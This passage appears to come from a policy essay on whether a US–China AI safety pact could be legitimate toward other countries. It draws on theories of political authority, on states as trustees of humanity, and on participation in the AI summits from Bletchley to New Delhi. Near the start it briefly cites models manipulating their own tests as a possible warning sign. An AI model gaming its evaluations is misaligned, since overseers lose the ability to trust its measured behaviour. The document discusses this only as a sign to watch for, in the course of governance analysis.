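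The argument does not require the two powers to be generous or to trust each other, because neither would gain from losing control of its own systems, as Wagman (2026) points out in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. Wagman, a former chair of the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the international anti-money-laundering body, thinks they need to agree only about catastrophic risks. They could settle on warning signs, such as AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research or models getting better at manipulating their own tests, and slow or stop certain kinds of development when those signs appeared.

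### Why good results might be enough

This argument rests on the idea of output legitimacy. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, Scharpf (1998) argues that people have a duty to obey a government when it solves problems they cannot solve individually, through markets, or through voluntary cooperation. A runaway AI system is such a problem for almost every country, since Ghana, for example, cannot regulate a laboratory in California.

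Scharpf also shows how requiring everyone's consent can leave a problem unsolved. In an AI version of his example, countries A, B and C negotiate a limit on training. The only practical levels of strictness are 1, 3 and 5, and 0 means no limit. A prefers 1, B prefers 3 and C prefers 5, and each is unhappier the further the limit is from its preference. A limit of 3 would suit the group best. But 3 is two steps from A's preference and no limit is only one step away, so A would refuse. Unless the others compensate A, the three can agree only on the weakest limit. A negotiation among nearly 200 governments would probably include several countries like A.

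By Scharpf's standard, a country that depends on others to solve a problem can ask for a result that is better than no agreement and as close to its aims as the bargaining allows, though it cannot expect the result to match its wishes. A fast US–China pact could easily leave Ghana better off than no agreement, but it would be less likely to come close to Ghana's aims, since nobody would have bargained for them.

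*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane 2006) sets a more demanding standard for bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the UN Security Council. An institution must be minimally acceptable morally, meaning that it does not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security and subsistence. A limit on AI training would pass easily, but bombing a data centre in a city might not. The institution must also bring comparative benefit, so its claim to legitimacy weakens if a feasible alternative would do significantly better and switching to it would not be too burdensome. The standard does not require every state's consent, because that would give tyrannies a veto, or full justice, because people disagree too much about what justice is.

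Buchanan and Keohane's remaining criterion is institutional integrity, which requires an institution to act roughly as it claims to. They cite Randall Stone's finding that the International Monetary Fund relaxed its enforcement in the 1990s for borrowers with powerful patrons. An AI pact would have the same fault if it exempted states friendly with its founders.

An institution that meets more of these criteria has a stronger claim to rule. One that fails one or two could still be legitimate if nothing else was feasible, the alternative was "sufficiently grim", and there was reason to think the institution could and would correct the fault. Human extinction is clearly grim enough, but defenders of an AI pact would find it harder to show that two governments with vetoes would correct a fault that suited them both.

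Buchanan and Keohane also presume that an institution is illegitimate unless it has the continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights. This presumption counts against a US–China pact that India, Japan and Germany have not accepted, but it has exceptions. If a democracy is waging an unjust war, for example, its objections do not discredit an institution that exists to restrain such wars. Similarly, the objections of a democracy with a reckless AI project of its own would not discredit the pact, but those of a democracy that merely wanted a say in the rules would still count against it.

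The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers more direct support. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's, and answers that authority can serve the people under it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of International Law* explains that, on this view, one party has authority over a second if the second would act better on the reasons it already has by following the first's directions than by deciding alone. For example, a health ministry with no AI specialists already has reason to keep dangerous systems out of its hospitals. If it would do this more reliably by following an American and Chinese list of unsafe models than by guessing, the list has some authority over it. A ministry with its own experienced testers might have no such reason to follow the list.

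Raz added that on some matters it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide well. People should choose their own spouses, for instance, even if a committee would choose better. Scherz, in *You Can’t Tell Me What to Do!*, argues that states have few such matters, because most of what they do affects their own citizens or people abroad. On this view, a government might claim that the design of its flag is its own business, but it could not claim this about training an AI system that endangers its neighbours.

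### An example with invented figures

How far the argument supports a fast pact depends on the alternatives. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year. The chance of avoiding one for ten years is then 0.99 to the tenth power, or 90.4%, which leaves a risk of 9.6%. A safety researcher at Anthropic warned in September of a 10% chance that AI could "kill all humans" over the next decade, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), though analysts disagree about how likely such a disaster is.

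A fast pact between two states cuts the yearly risk to 0.6%. An inclusive pact has the same effect but starts three years later.

| Course (all figures invented) | Yearly risk | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 1% | 9.6% |
| Fast two-state pact | 0.6% | 5.8% |
| Inclusive pact, three years later | 1% for three years, then 0.6% | 7.0% |
| Fast pact that outsiders resent | 0.9% | 8.6% |
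| Fast pact that outsiders resent until it admits them after three years | 0.9% for three years, then 0.6% | 6.7% |

If exclusion does no harm, the fast pact is better than the inclusive one. Its risk of catastrophe is 1.1 percentage points lower, which would save roughly 90 million lives on average if the catastrophe killed everyone. This is a serious reason not to wait for a better procedure.

But exclusion could well do harm. Governments that resented the pact might conceal incidents, host companies that wanted to escape the limits, or start projects of their own. If this added 0.3 percentage points of risk a year, the ten-year risk under the fast pact would rise to 8.6%, which is better than no agreement but worse than waiting. Waiting gives up a benefit of 0.4 points a year for three years, or 1.2 points in all. Resentment would cancel that advantage if it added about 0.12 points a year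 over ten years, so the fast pact is worse than waiting if resentment undoes more than about three-tenths of its annual benefit.

Over twenty years, the threshold falls to about 0.06 points, because the delay happens only once while the resentment continues. If reluctant governments weakened the inclusive pact so that it cut yearly risk only to 0.8%, the threshold would rise to about 0.26 points. Nobody knows how much risk resentful governments would add, and the record of the NPT, where resentment reduced cooperation more than compliance, provides no figure.

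The two powers could instead start at once and admit other states as full members after three years, as in the last row of the table. If that ended the resentment, the total risk would be 6.7%, slightly lower than if they had waited for everyone. Speed is therefore a good reason for two states to begin without the others, but it does not justify keeping the others out once there has been time to include them.

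The calculation is also uncomfortable because it counts outsiders' objections only to the extent that those outsiders could increase the risk. India could probably add 0.12 points a year to the risk but Sudan probably could not, so two governments that cared only about minimising risk would court India and ignore Sudan. Sudan's people would still gain from the lower risk, but their claim to a say would need some other basis, such as duties that governments owe to foreigners.

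### Whether the 2026 summits lowered the risk

Shortly before the Washington summit, Leicht and Singer (2026), two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described how far governments were from limiting AI development. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* discusses the calls for a slowdown that leaders of American AI companies had just made. Singer noted that the science of verifying a slowdown was still young, and that China's foreign ministry had dismissed the calls as "fearmongering". Singer thought Beijing's position might change as Chinese companies saw more evidence of danger in their own models. Leicht warned that almost as much risk would remain if even one major developer did not slow down.

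After the summit, analysts told ABC News that substantial cooperation was unlikely soon, because both countries see AI as central to their economic and military rivalry. Modest steps might still lead to closer diplomacy. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their belief in AI's competitive value "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together".

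Nothing the two governments announced in Washington or Shenzhen limits what a company may develop, so there is no basis for assuming a fall in risk like the one from 1% to 0.6%. The incident channel might lower the risk slightly by speeding up a warning. Two American companies may have done more to reduce it on their own. In the same month as the Washington summit, Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, scaled back his company's development.

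The benefits of a strong pact cannot justify the two governments' claims to leadership while they have not made one.

### A catastrophe that does not happen

Farmers downstream can see whether a dam stops the yearly floods, but outsiders would find it much harder to see whether an AI pact worked. On the invented figures, the world has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe if there is no pact, and a 94% chance with the fast one. If an outsider starts out thinking the pact is equally likely to work as intended or to do nothing, ten years without a catastrophe should raise their estimate that it works from 50% to only 51%.

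This is a particular problem for a defence based on Raz. In a passage quoted by Scherz, Raz writes that an authority's legitimacy "must be knowable to its subjects", because otherwise their belief in it is haphazard. A pact could do exactly what its signatories promised and still fail this condition in Ghana if people there had no way of knowing that it was legitimate.

Defenders can reply that outsiders could look at other evidence, such as whether companies had stopped their largest training runs, whether dangerous incidents were becoming rarer, and what inspectors had found. People judge nuclear safety regulators similarly, without waiting for a meltdown. This is a good reply only if the parties publish what they know. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds such information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic examine the car. They accept that secrecy is sometimes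 useful, since negotiators tend to posture in public, but they put the burden of proof on those who want it. By that standard, the United States and China owe outsiders an explanation for not saying what counts as an AI incident.

### Who decides which risks count

Bessent's list for the dialogue included runaway agents and non-state actors, which threaten the American and Chinese governments. Other countries might add dangers from those governments or their companies, such as exported surveillance systems, autonomous weapons, or permanent dependence on two foreign suppliers. A pact could reduce the risk of catastrophe while making some of these dangers worse, for example by ensuring that only American and Chinese companies ever owned the most capable models.

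Wagman would leave surveillance and military use out of the pact because the two powers are unlikely to agree on them soon. That is a sensible way to get a deal, but the people it leaves unprotected would have had no say in the choice.

Scharpf recognised that good results can justify a decision only if they serve a common interest, and that within a country a shared political identity helps settle whose interests are common. He quotes the legal scholar Joseph Weiler, who imagined Germany absorbing Denmark and giving the Danes full representation in the German parliament. Weiler was sure that the Danes would reject rule by a German majority, even though they would have the representation that countries outside a US–China pact would lack.

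Survival is the best candidate for an interest that everyone shares, and people can want it without feeling kinship with Americans or Chinese. This is a convincing justification for a pact that covers only catastrophe. It weakens as the parties add other subjects, because a rule about disinformation or the export of models would serve some countries better than others. Wagman's short list is therefore easier to justify to outsiders than a long one, as long as the two powers don't later extend it on their own.

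### Knowing best and being in charge

Even if the pact lowers the risk, outsiders can see this, and everyone agrees on which risks matter, the states that made it might still have no right to rule. In *Democratic Authority*, the American philosopher David Estlund (2007) argues that inferring that people should be in charge because they know best is a fallacy, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know exactly what a patient needs, but the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

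Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do. But he thinks a claim to authority must be acceptable from every reasonable point of view, including many mistaken ones but not those of the crazy or the vicious. A Brazilian government could reasonably doubt that two rivals with large AI industries are the best judges of how dangerous AI is. That doubt would defeat their claim to authority over Brazil even if they were right.

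In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of an exchange about democracy, the economist Bryan Caplan disagreed with Estlund, arguing that "because I know best" is a much more satisfactory justification for authority than "because there are more of us". He has a point in a sudden emergency, since passengers on a sinking ship should listen to whoever knows how to launch the lifeboats. But the United States and China would claim authority for years, on a subject where experts disagree.

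In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, Darwall (2011) makes a related objection to Raz, arguing that helping people act on their own reasons is the wrong kind of reason for having authority over them. A skilled investor might manage a neighbour's savings better than the neighbour does, but that doesn't give the investor the right to tell the neighbour what to do with them. According to *The Limits of Razian Authority*, Scott Hershovitz objects that Raz's test would make a rational and expert dictator legitimate.

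Estlund himself offers the best reply to these objections. Consent given at gunpoint has no moral effect, and Estlund argues that a refusal can also have none if it is wrong to refuse. Suppose a friend who has helped a man a great deal now needs help cleaning a garage, and the man wrongly refuses to work under the friend's direction. He is under the friend's authority anyway, by what Estlund calls normative consent. If a government rejected a pact merely to spite Washington, even though the pact was fair and would protect millions of people, its refusal might likewise have no moral effect.

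This reasoning would give the two powers only limited support. In Estlund's example, the friend gains the authority to direct the work but no right to use force, so the same reasoning would not justify an attack on another country's data centre. It also applies only if refusing is wrong. A government that would join a pact with a vote on future limits does nothing wrong by rejecting one without a vote, unless the danger is so close that there is no time to improve the terms. Washington and Beijing could therefore claim this kind of authority in an emergency, but their claim would weaken as they gained time to offer better terms.

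Estlund uses the jury trial as a model of authority that holds even when it makes mistakes. People should generally accept even a wrong verdict, because a trial tends to find the truth and does not rest on a claim that some citizens are wiser than others. A council of two great powers is more like a trial in which two of the interested parties serve as the jury. It would be easier to accept if it used independent testers, published the evidence, and let other countries respond before changing the limits.

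Wider membership would also help justify deciding for others. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that states have at least a provisional duty to adopt a code of practice once "a significant number of states, encompassing a significant population" have agreed on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also required that this wider acceptance make the subscribing state and the international order more legitimate. The United States and China have about a fifth of the world's people but are only two states.

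### Who gains most

About four-fifths of the people a successful pact would protect live outside the United States and China, so its defenders can fairly say that outsiders would benefit most, measured in lives. But the commercial gains would go mainly to American and Chinese companies, which would keep their head start.

Buchanan and Keohane acknowledge the complaint that rich countries take an unjustifiably large share of the benefits even when everyone gains. They don't build a particular rule of fairness into their standard, because people disagree about whether fairness requires equality, and equality of what. A government could therefore consider the division of benefits unfair and still have reason to accept the pact. They would leave it to informed public argument to determine how unfair the division could be before the pact lost its legitimacy, and outsiders must be able to join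 that argument.

Scharpf's example of the three countries suggests compensating those that a limit would hurt. Country A refused a limit of 3 because it would rather have had no limit. If B and C each gave A one unit of their gain, A would be better off than with no limit, and B and C would still do better than under the weak limit that A preferred. In an AI pact, the payment could be a share of the benefits, such as computing power that Brazilian companies could use for approved work. The more Washington and Beijing gain from the pact, the more easily they can afford such payments. If they claimed that a limit would save tens of millions of lives but were willing to spend almost nothing to compensate the countries it held back, those countries would have reason to doubt either the estimate or the motive.

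## Governments as trustees for people outside their borders

People in Sudan need a right to be heard that does not depend on their power to cause trouble. Some international lawyers argue that a government holds its power partly in trust for people abroad. If so, a government would owe people in Sudan a hearing and an explanation even if it could safely ignore them.

### Two hundred families in one building

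In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, the Israeli international lawyer Eyal Benvenisti (2013) compares a state today to a small flat in a "densely packed high-rise" where two hundred families live and none can leave. In the past, he writes, a state was more like a large estate that rivers or deserts cut off from its neighbours.

In an online debate about the article, *AJIL Symposium* (2013), Benvenisti argues on three grounds that these neighbours owe each other something. The first is self-determination, since people cannot run their own lives if foreign governments shape those lives without listening to them. The second is the equal moral worth of all individuals, which obliges a government to justify treating foreigners differently from citizens. The third is that the earth belongs to everyone, so a state that keeps part of it for itself owes others an explanation. The third ground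 fits AI least well because chips and models are man-made.

Benvenisti derives a few duties from these grounds. A government must take foreigners' interests into account, let those affected speak, and answer to them to some degree, in practice by giving reasons. It must also yield to their interests when its own people lose nothing by it, and accept some loss when the alternative is a catastrophe. It may still put its citizens first and reject foreigners' requests.

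If American officials planned to withdraw a model that clinics in Kenya use to read scans, they would have to consider the effect on the clinics, let the clinics comment, and explain the decision to them. If the officials could delay the withdrawal by six months without any loss to Americans, they would have to wait. But if the model was helping people make a deadly virus, the officials could withdraw it at once.

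### What a fiduciary owes

A fiduciary is someone with power over another person's affairs who must use it for that person's benefit, such as a company director or a trustee managing an orphan's inheritance. The law is strict with fiduciaries because the people they serve often cannot watch them. In *Keech v Sandford*, an English case of 1726, a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took the new lease himself. The court made him hand over the lease and its profits, even though the child could not have obtained it. If trustees could keep such leases, they would be tempted not to try hard to renew them for the children they served.

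The law professors Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent apply this idea to states in *Fiduciaries of humanity* (2016). *The Internal Morality of International Law* (2018) restates their argument, beginning with the principle that nobody may dictate terms to an equal. States can protect people from such domination, and international law gives them public power on condition that they use it on behalf of everyone subject to it. A public act is therefore legitimate only if people can understand it as done in the name of those it binds. Torture could never pass this test, but health warnings on cigarette packets do, even though they limit free expression.

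In Benvenisti's theory, the duties arise when a decision affects foreigners, while in Criddle and Fox-Decent's they arise from power over them. The philosopher David Luban adds in *R2H and the Prospects For Peace* (2018) that Benvenisti focuses on states, and Criddle and Fox-Decent mainly on international organisations, though they also treat states as humanity's fiduciaries in fields such as refugee law. The US–China incident channel sets no rules for outsiders, so it probably triggers only Benvenisti's duties. Australia could invoke these to ask for a hearing on what counts as an incident. A council that limited AI training worldwide would trigger both sets of duties.

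Criddle and Fox-Decent are also stricter than Benvenisti because they condemn arbitrary power over others even if its holder never abuses it. Under the draft superintelligence treaty, Washington or Beijing could veto an exemption for a Brazilian company, and a promise to use the veto kindly would not answer their objection. Benvenisti's minimal duties might allow the veto if Brazil got a hearing and was given reasons for the decision.

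### Where foreigners already have a right to be heard

The clearest precedent comes from trade law. In 1989 the US Congress restricted imports of shrimp from countries whose boats used nets that trapped sea turtles. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in a case known as Shrimp–Turtle. In October 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, accepted that protecting turtles was a legitimate aim but objected to how American officials had pursued it. The officials had negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas without seriously trying to reach one with the four complainants. They had given Caribbean countries three years to adapt and the complainants about four months. A country that applied for permission to export got no formal hearing, no written reasons and no appeal.

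The ban survived in a revised form, although Ganesh (2017), in *Unilateral Jurisdiction to Provide Global Public Goods*, writes that it was "ultimately scuppered". The United States changed its procedures and opened talks, and in 2001 the Appellate Body let the revised measure stand. The complainants had won a fairer procedure, but they could not veto the measure and still had to protect turtles to sell shrimp to Americans.

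A 1957 arbitration between France and Spain had a similar result. France wanted to divert water from Lake Lanoux, in the Pyrenees, through a power station and return an equal amount before the river reached Spain. The tribunal held that France had to consult Spain in good faith and take its interests seriously, but did not need its consent.

Benvenisti also cites rules on warnings and information. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships of mines in its waters. The UN convention on shared rivers requires a state to give its neighbours notice and technical data before carrying out works that could seriously harm them. In 2005, a committee under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on environmental decisions, found that Ukraine had not properly involved the public in planning a canal through the Danube delta.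 The committee counted interested foreign organisations as part of that public.

The International Court of Justice used the phrase "trustees of humanity" in its 2025 opinion on climate change. Benvenisti argues that the opinion supports his theory in several respects, according to an abstract in International Law Reporter's *Benvenisti* (2026). The support is limited, because the Court was describing what present generations owe to later ones. It also treated the principle as a guide to interpreting other rules, not as a duty in itself, as Völkerrechtsblog explains. The Court separately found that states have a customary duty to prevent significant harm to the climate and to cooperate to that end, according to UCLouvain's *ICJ, Advisory Opinion of 23 July 2025, Obligations of States*. This finding may be more useful to outsiders, because lawyers could argue for a similar duty on AI, though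 no court has yet recognised one.

None of these precedents would settle a dispute over AI chips. Several rest on treaties that the parties had joined, and WTO members may depart from trade rules to protect their essential security, an exception the United States would surely invoke. The WTO's Appellate Body stopped hearing appeals in December 2019, after the United States blocked new appointments. The cases suggest that powerful states can tolerate duties to hear foreigners, but they are weaker evidence that anyone could enforce such duties against those states in a dispute over chips.

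### Five limits on a chip cap

Together, the theories of Benvenisti, Criddle and Fox-Decent suggest limits on what two great powers may settle between themselves, although the theories were not designed for AI. The United States and China might, for example, agree to a clause promising that their companies will together sell no more than 1,000 advanced AI chips a year to any country outside their pact.

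The two governments could not bargain away outsiders' basic interests, such as health and physical safety. The clause would therefore need an exemption for chips that run hospitals, power grids or flood warnings. Washington also could not accept a lower cap for India in return for Chinese purchases of American soybeans.

Before the cap took effect, other governments would get notice and a hearing. They would see the draft and the technical case for it, and have perhaps ninety days to respond. They might use that time to stockpile chips, but the two powers could prevent this by counting every chip sold after the day of notice towards the first year's allowance. In a real emergency, the two powers could impose the cap first and hold the hearing within a month.

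Publishing the reasons for the clause would expose its weak points. The same limit of 1,000 chips for every country allows Iceland one chip for roughly every 400 people and India one for every 1.4 million. Criddle and Fox-Decent want public authorities to treat like cases alike, and their theory is ultimately about people more than states. The two governments might have a good answer, for example that the danger depends on the size of a computing cluster rather than how many people it serves. But they would have to state it publicly, and India could then dispute it.

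The rule against private gain is harder to apply. A country that cannot buy chips may have to rent them, and the most likely suppliers are American and Chinese cloud companies. Under *Keech v Sandford*, the two powers would have to give up any extra profit the cap produced, even if the cap was justified. But nobody could measure that profit exactly, and a state that may favour its own citizens is not a pure trustee. A weaker, more practical rule would bar the companies from raising their prices to countries under the cap, or from building data centres there with chips that local firms were not allowed to buy. According to Ganesh, Benvenisti also forbids governments from taking payment for accommodating foreign interests when they lose nothing by doing so. Washington therefore could not demand a mining contract in return for a harmless exemption.

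Finally, someone other than the two governments would have to review their decisions. A panel with a majority of members from other countries could hear complaints about refused exemptions and send bad decisions back. Criddle and Fox-Decent favour impartial arbitration or a court if negotiation fails. Ganesh is more willing than they are to let a state act alone abroad to provide public goods, but still requires it to answer legal challenges before an international tribunal. Washington and Beijing would probably find review the hardest limit to accept, because a reviewer could change the result, while giving notice and reasons would mainly take time.

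### Trusteeship and empire

Colonial governments also called themselves trustees. The eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel believed that the earth belonged to all mankind, and used this idea to justify taking land from people who, in his view, made too little use of it. The European powers that met in Berlin in 1884–85 to regulate the division of Africa professed concern for the "moral and material well-being" of its inhabitants. Benvenisti (2015) acknowledges both examples in *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*.

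After the First World War, the League of Nations handed former German and Ottoman territories to countries such as Britain, France and South Africa, to govern as mandates until the League considered their peoples ready to govern themselves. South Africa extended apartheid to its mandate, now Namibia. The UN General Assembly declared the mandate over in 1966, but South Africa kept control until 1990. The *Introduction* to a 2015 journal issue on sovereign trusteeship calls the idea "deeply embedded within the brutal imperialism of past centuries".

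The United Nations turned most of the remaining mandates into trust territories, with better safeguards. The governing powers reported to a Trusteeship Council, and inhabitants could petition it. The Marshall Islanders, who lived under American trusteeship, petitioned in April 1954 for an end to nuclear tests, after fallout from a hydrogen bomb test had burned and sickened people on nearby atolls. The United States had a seat on the Council, so it helped decide a complaint about its own conduct. The Council considered the petition and urged more precautions but let the tests continue, and they went on until 1958. The trusteeship system ended in 1994, when Palau, the last trust territory, became independent.

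This history supports the charge that a trustee nobody appointed and nobody can remove is just a ruler, even if it behaves well. In ordinary law, a court can remove a bad trustee, but no court could take control of the chip supply away from Washington and Beijing. McCrudden (2013), in *AJIL Symposium*, also argues that Benvenisti has no solid historical evidence that humanity ever delegated power to states. He suspects paternalism when Benvenisti asks whether clinging to an old idea of sovereignty still serves weak states well.

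Benvenisti replies that the duties exist because "we should not trust our trustees". The powerful must therefore prove that they are serving others' interests and accept monitoring. He prefers "trusteeship" to gentler words such as "stewardship" because its history is a warning. His version also gives foreigners a voice in the powerful state's decisions, unlike colonial trusteeship, which let that state control foreigners' decisions.

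Luban replies that the former colonies are now sovereign, and that every state would be both a trustee and a beneficiary. The duties would then be formally mutual, but states would still have unequal power. Brazil might owe Americans the same consideration it receives, but it cannot cap their supply of chips. Armin von Bogdandy and Dana Schmalz similarly object in Opinio Juris' *AJIL Symposium* (2013) that the image of the high-rise "neglects huge differences between states".

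Benvenisti's own reply is better. He presented trusteeship as a limit on powerful states, not a licence for them to intervene. But his later work weakens this reply. In a 2014 essay that Ganesh quotes, he writes that trusteeship offers "a clear endorsement to democracies that wish to unilaterally promote global welfare" and that foreigners affected by such policies must consider complying. Two powers could use this to defend a chip cap, although it would cover at most one of them because it endorses only democracies.

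Ordinary law offers a better answer to the complaint that nobody appointed the trustee. Someone who takes charge of an orphan's money without permission must account for all of it, but doing so does not make them the child's guardian. The United States and China would likewise owe outsiders notice of their decisions, reasons for them and a way to have them reviewed, because the two powers had taken control of something outsiders needed. Meeting these duties would make a chip cap less objectionable, but would not by itself give the two powers the right to impose one.

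For the most serious measures, a hearing may not be enough. Fox-Decent and Ian Dahlman, whose article the *Introduction* summarises, build their own model of trusteeship around the duty to consult indigenous peoples, drawing on cases from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. In *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007), the court required a people's consent, as well as consultation, for large projects that would greatly affect their land. A similar rule for AI might let two powers limit their own exports after a hearing, but require a country's consent before their inspectors entered its data centres.

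### Citizens first

Another objection is that governments should serve their own people, who pay for them and have to live under their decisions. Benvenisti largely avoids this conflict by letting governments put citizens first and, except in a catastrophe, asking them to yield to outsiders only when their citizens lose nothing by it. This makes the duty easy to accept but rather weak. Every extra chip sold under a safety cap might add a little risk, so the two powers could nearly always claim that an exemption would leave their own citizens worse off.

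Ganesh thinks the duty to accommodate harmless requests is also too broad. A stranger who slips into a house at night only to admire the sleeping owner does no damage, but the owner surely has no duty to allow it. A government could likewise refuse some requests that would do it no harm, so outsiders would need to show why they were entitled to what they asked for.

Luban addresses the harder case, where helping outsiders requires sacrifice from citizens. He argues that citizens are part of humanity too, and that controlling dangers that cross borders serves their long-term interests and their grandchildren's. He adds that a majority's right to decide has limits, since voters have no right to launch a war of aggression. Like the argument from good results, this argument is more convincing about catastrophe than about who should get scarce chips. Tamrat (2017), in *Fiduciaries of Humanity*,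 a review of Criddle and Fox-Decent's book, notes that states frustrate the ideal of trusteeship by pursuing their individual interests.

Ethan Leib and Stephen Galoob object that a true fiduciary must deliberate with the beneficiary's interests foremost, whereas under international law it matters only whether states comply. Criddle and Fox-Decent reply, according to Luban, that this misdescribes fiduciary relationships. In any case, outsiders could not inspect Washington's or Beijing's motives, but they could check whether a hearing took place and whether the published reasons addressed what they had said.

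Benvenisti makes an exception for catastrophes, when governments owe foreigners more. A government must then accept some sacrifice to protect them, even if its own citizens would rather not. If advanced AI threatens a catastrophe, the Europeans who wanted slower development in September 2026 had a claim on Washington and Beijing that neither government met. The duty would also bind states outside a pact. If India hosted a training run that seriously endangered people elsewhere, it would owe them a hearing and might have to stop the run.

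## Who was invited to the AI summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

A government that owes foreigners a hearing about AI needs a forum for it. The most prominent candidates so far have been the four AI summits at Bletchley Park in England, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The hosts chose the guests, and the number of states signing the main text grew from 28 to nearly 90. None of the texts is binding. They are still useful evidence of how much say other governments have had over advanced AI, although a government's signature is a poor measure of its influence.

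In the table, a small state is one with fewer than a million people.

| Summit and host | States taking part | Signatories of the main text | Notable refusals and absences | African, Latin American and small signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 (UK) | 28 | 28 states and the EU | No open refusal; Russia was not there | 3 African, 2 Latin American, no small states |
| Seoul, May 2024 (South Korea and UK) | 10 at the leaders' session, at least 27 at the ministers' | Leaders: 10 states and the EU. Ministers: 27 states and the EU | China, Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley | Leaders: none. Ministers: 3 African, 2 Latin American, no small states |
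| Paris, February 2025 (France, with India) | Participants from over 100 | 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission | United States and UK | 7 African, 4 Latin American, 4 small states (counting the Vatican) |
| New Delhi, February 2026 (India) | More than 100 | 87 states, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Nigeria, South Africa, Pakistan and Türkiye are not on the list | 12 African, 10 Latin American and Caribbean, 10 small states |

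The Bletchley names come from the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), and the names of the Seoul ministers come from its *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The New Delhi names come from the list under the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026). A few more states joined the declaration later. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) put the total at 92 in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection from the think tank Carnegie India.

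### What the guest lists signalled

A UK government notice, reposted by nen.press, promised a "small, but focused group" at Bletchley. When the government later announced the summit's declaration, it called the participants "leading AI nations" (UK government, 2023). That label suggests that a country earns a part in making the rules by being good at AI. This would explain the invitations to the United States, China and perhaps a dozen others, but hardly those to Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, the only African states there. Britain presumably invited these three partly to represent their continent, though the other 51 African governments had not chosen them.

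American industry bodies at Bletchley outnumbered African and Latin American governments combined by four to one. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit confirmed governments and organisations* names 27 foreign governments, and UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 40 industry bodies on the same list, half of them with headquarters in the United States. Companies could not sign the declaration, however. Natorski's *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that states have kept the final say over agendas, negotiations and commitments in such forums, even where the mix of participants seems to blur the difference between governments and companies.

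The Seoul summit ranked the governments more openly, because it produced two texts. Leaders of ten rich countries and the EU adopted a declaration, published by the UK government, that supported creating AI safety institutes to test advanced models for dangers and linking them in a network. The next day, ministers from a wider group of governments issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). India, Kenya and Chile signed only the ministers' text, so they endorsed general aims while others planned the institutions. The ranking was not completely fixed, since Kenya later joined the network of institutes.

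*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) proposes formally ranking states by splitting the summits into two tracks. The first would deal with governing the most advanced AI, and states would qualify for it through their AI capabilities, expert talent, regulations or authority over leading developers. The memo names fifteen states and the EU as likely members, none of them in Africa or Latin America. This core group would choose the hosts and supply the committee that ran the series. The second track would include more countries and discuss how AI could serve the public. Leading AI companies, including American ones, could observe the first track, but Nigeria would be excluded from it.

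Velasco and colleagues reason that a small group can reach agreement more easily and that countries with fewer resources already have seats in broader forums. Published criteria would also improve on a host's private choice, because an excluded state could dispute them or try to meet them. But the division assumes that countries without frontier developers care mainly about AI's benefits, when they are exposed to the same accidents as everyone else.

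### China's invitation to Bletchley

China was Britain's most disputed guest. According to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), the former prime minister Liz Truss wrote to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, a member of her own party, urging him to reconsider the invitation and work with allies. Sunak answered that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. They disagreed about whether to treat a rival as a rule-maker, and neither addressed the 165 UN members that were not at Bletchley.

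China attended and signed the declaration, endorsing its warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models a year before Xi and Biden's statement in Lima. Sunak probably had the better argument, since a declaration on frontier AI means much less without one of its two main developers. But on the second day, a smaller group of governments met the companies without China and agreed that governments should help test new models before release.

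China signed neither of the Seoul texts. An essay in India's World, *India's opportunity as a Rule-Shaper on Artificial Intelligence*, describes China's participation in Seoul and Paris as "visibly subdued", perhaps because it wanted to protect the way it governs AI at home. China endorsed the Paris and New Delhi texts. By then it was also inviting other countries to join its own initiatives, including a World AI Cooperation Organization that had 38 members in 2026, according to The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*.

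### India from guest to host

India was a guest at Bletchley and one of the ministerial signatories in Seoul. France then made it co-chair of the Paris summit, and a year later India hosted the summit in New Delhi. As Nolan (2026) notes in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, it was the first host from the Global South, a loose term for developing countries. Twenty-two heads of state or government came. India organised the meeting around seven themes, including skills, energy efficiency and wider access to AI resources.

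A government that dislikes its place in an informal series of meetings can work towards a better one, as India did. The NPT's fixed cut-off date made a similar rise in status impossible for India under that treaty. Singh and colleagues conclude that a country from the Global South can set the terms of a major technology negotiation and win broad agreement to them.

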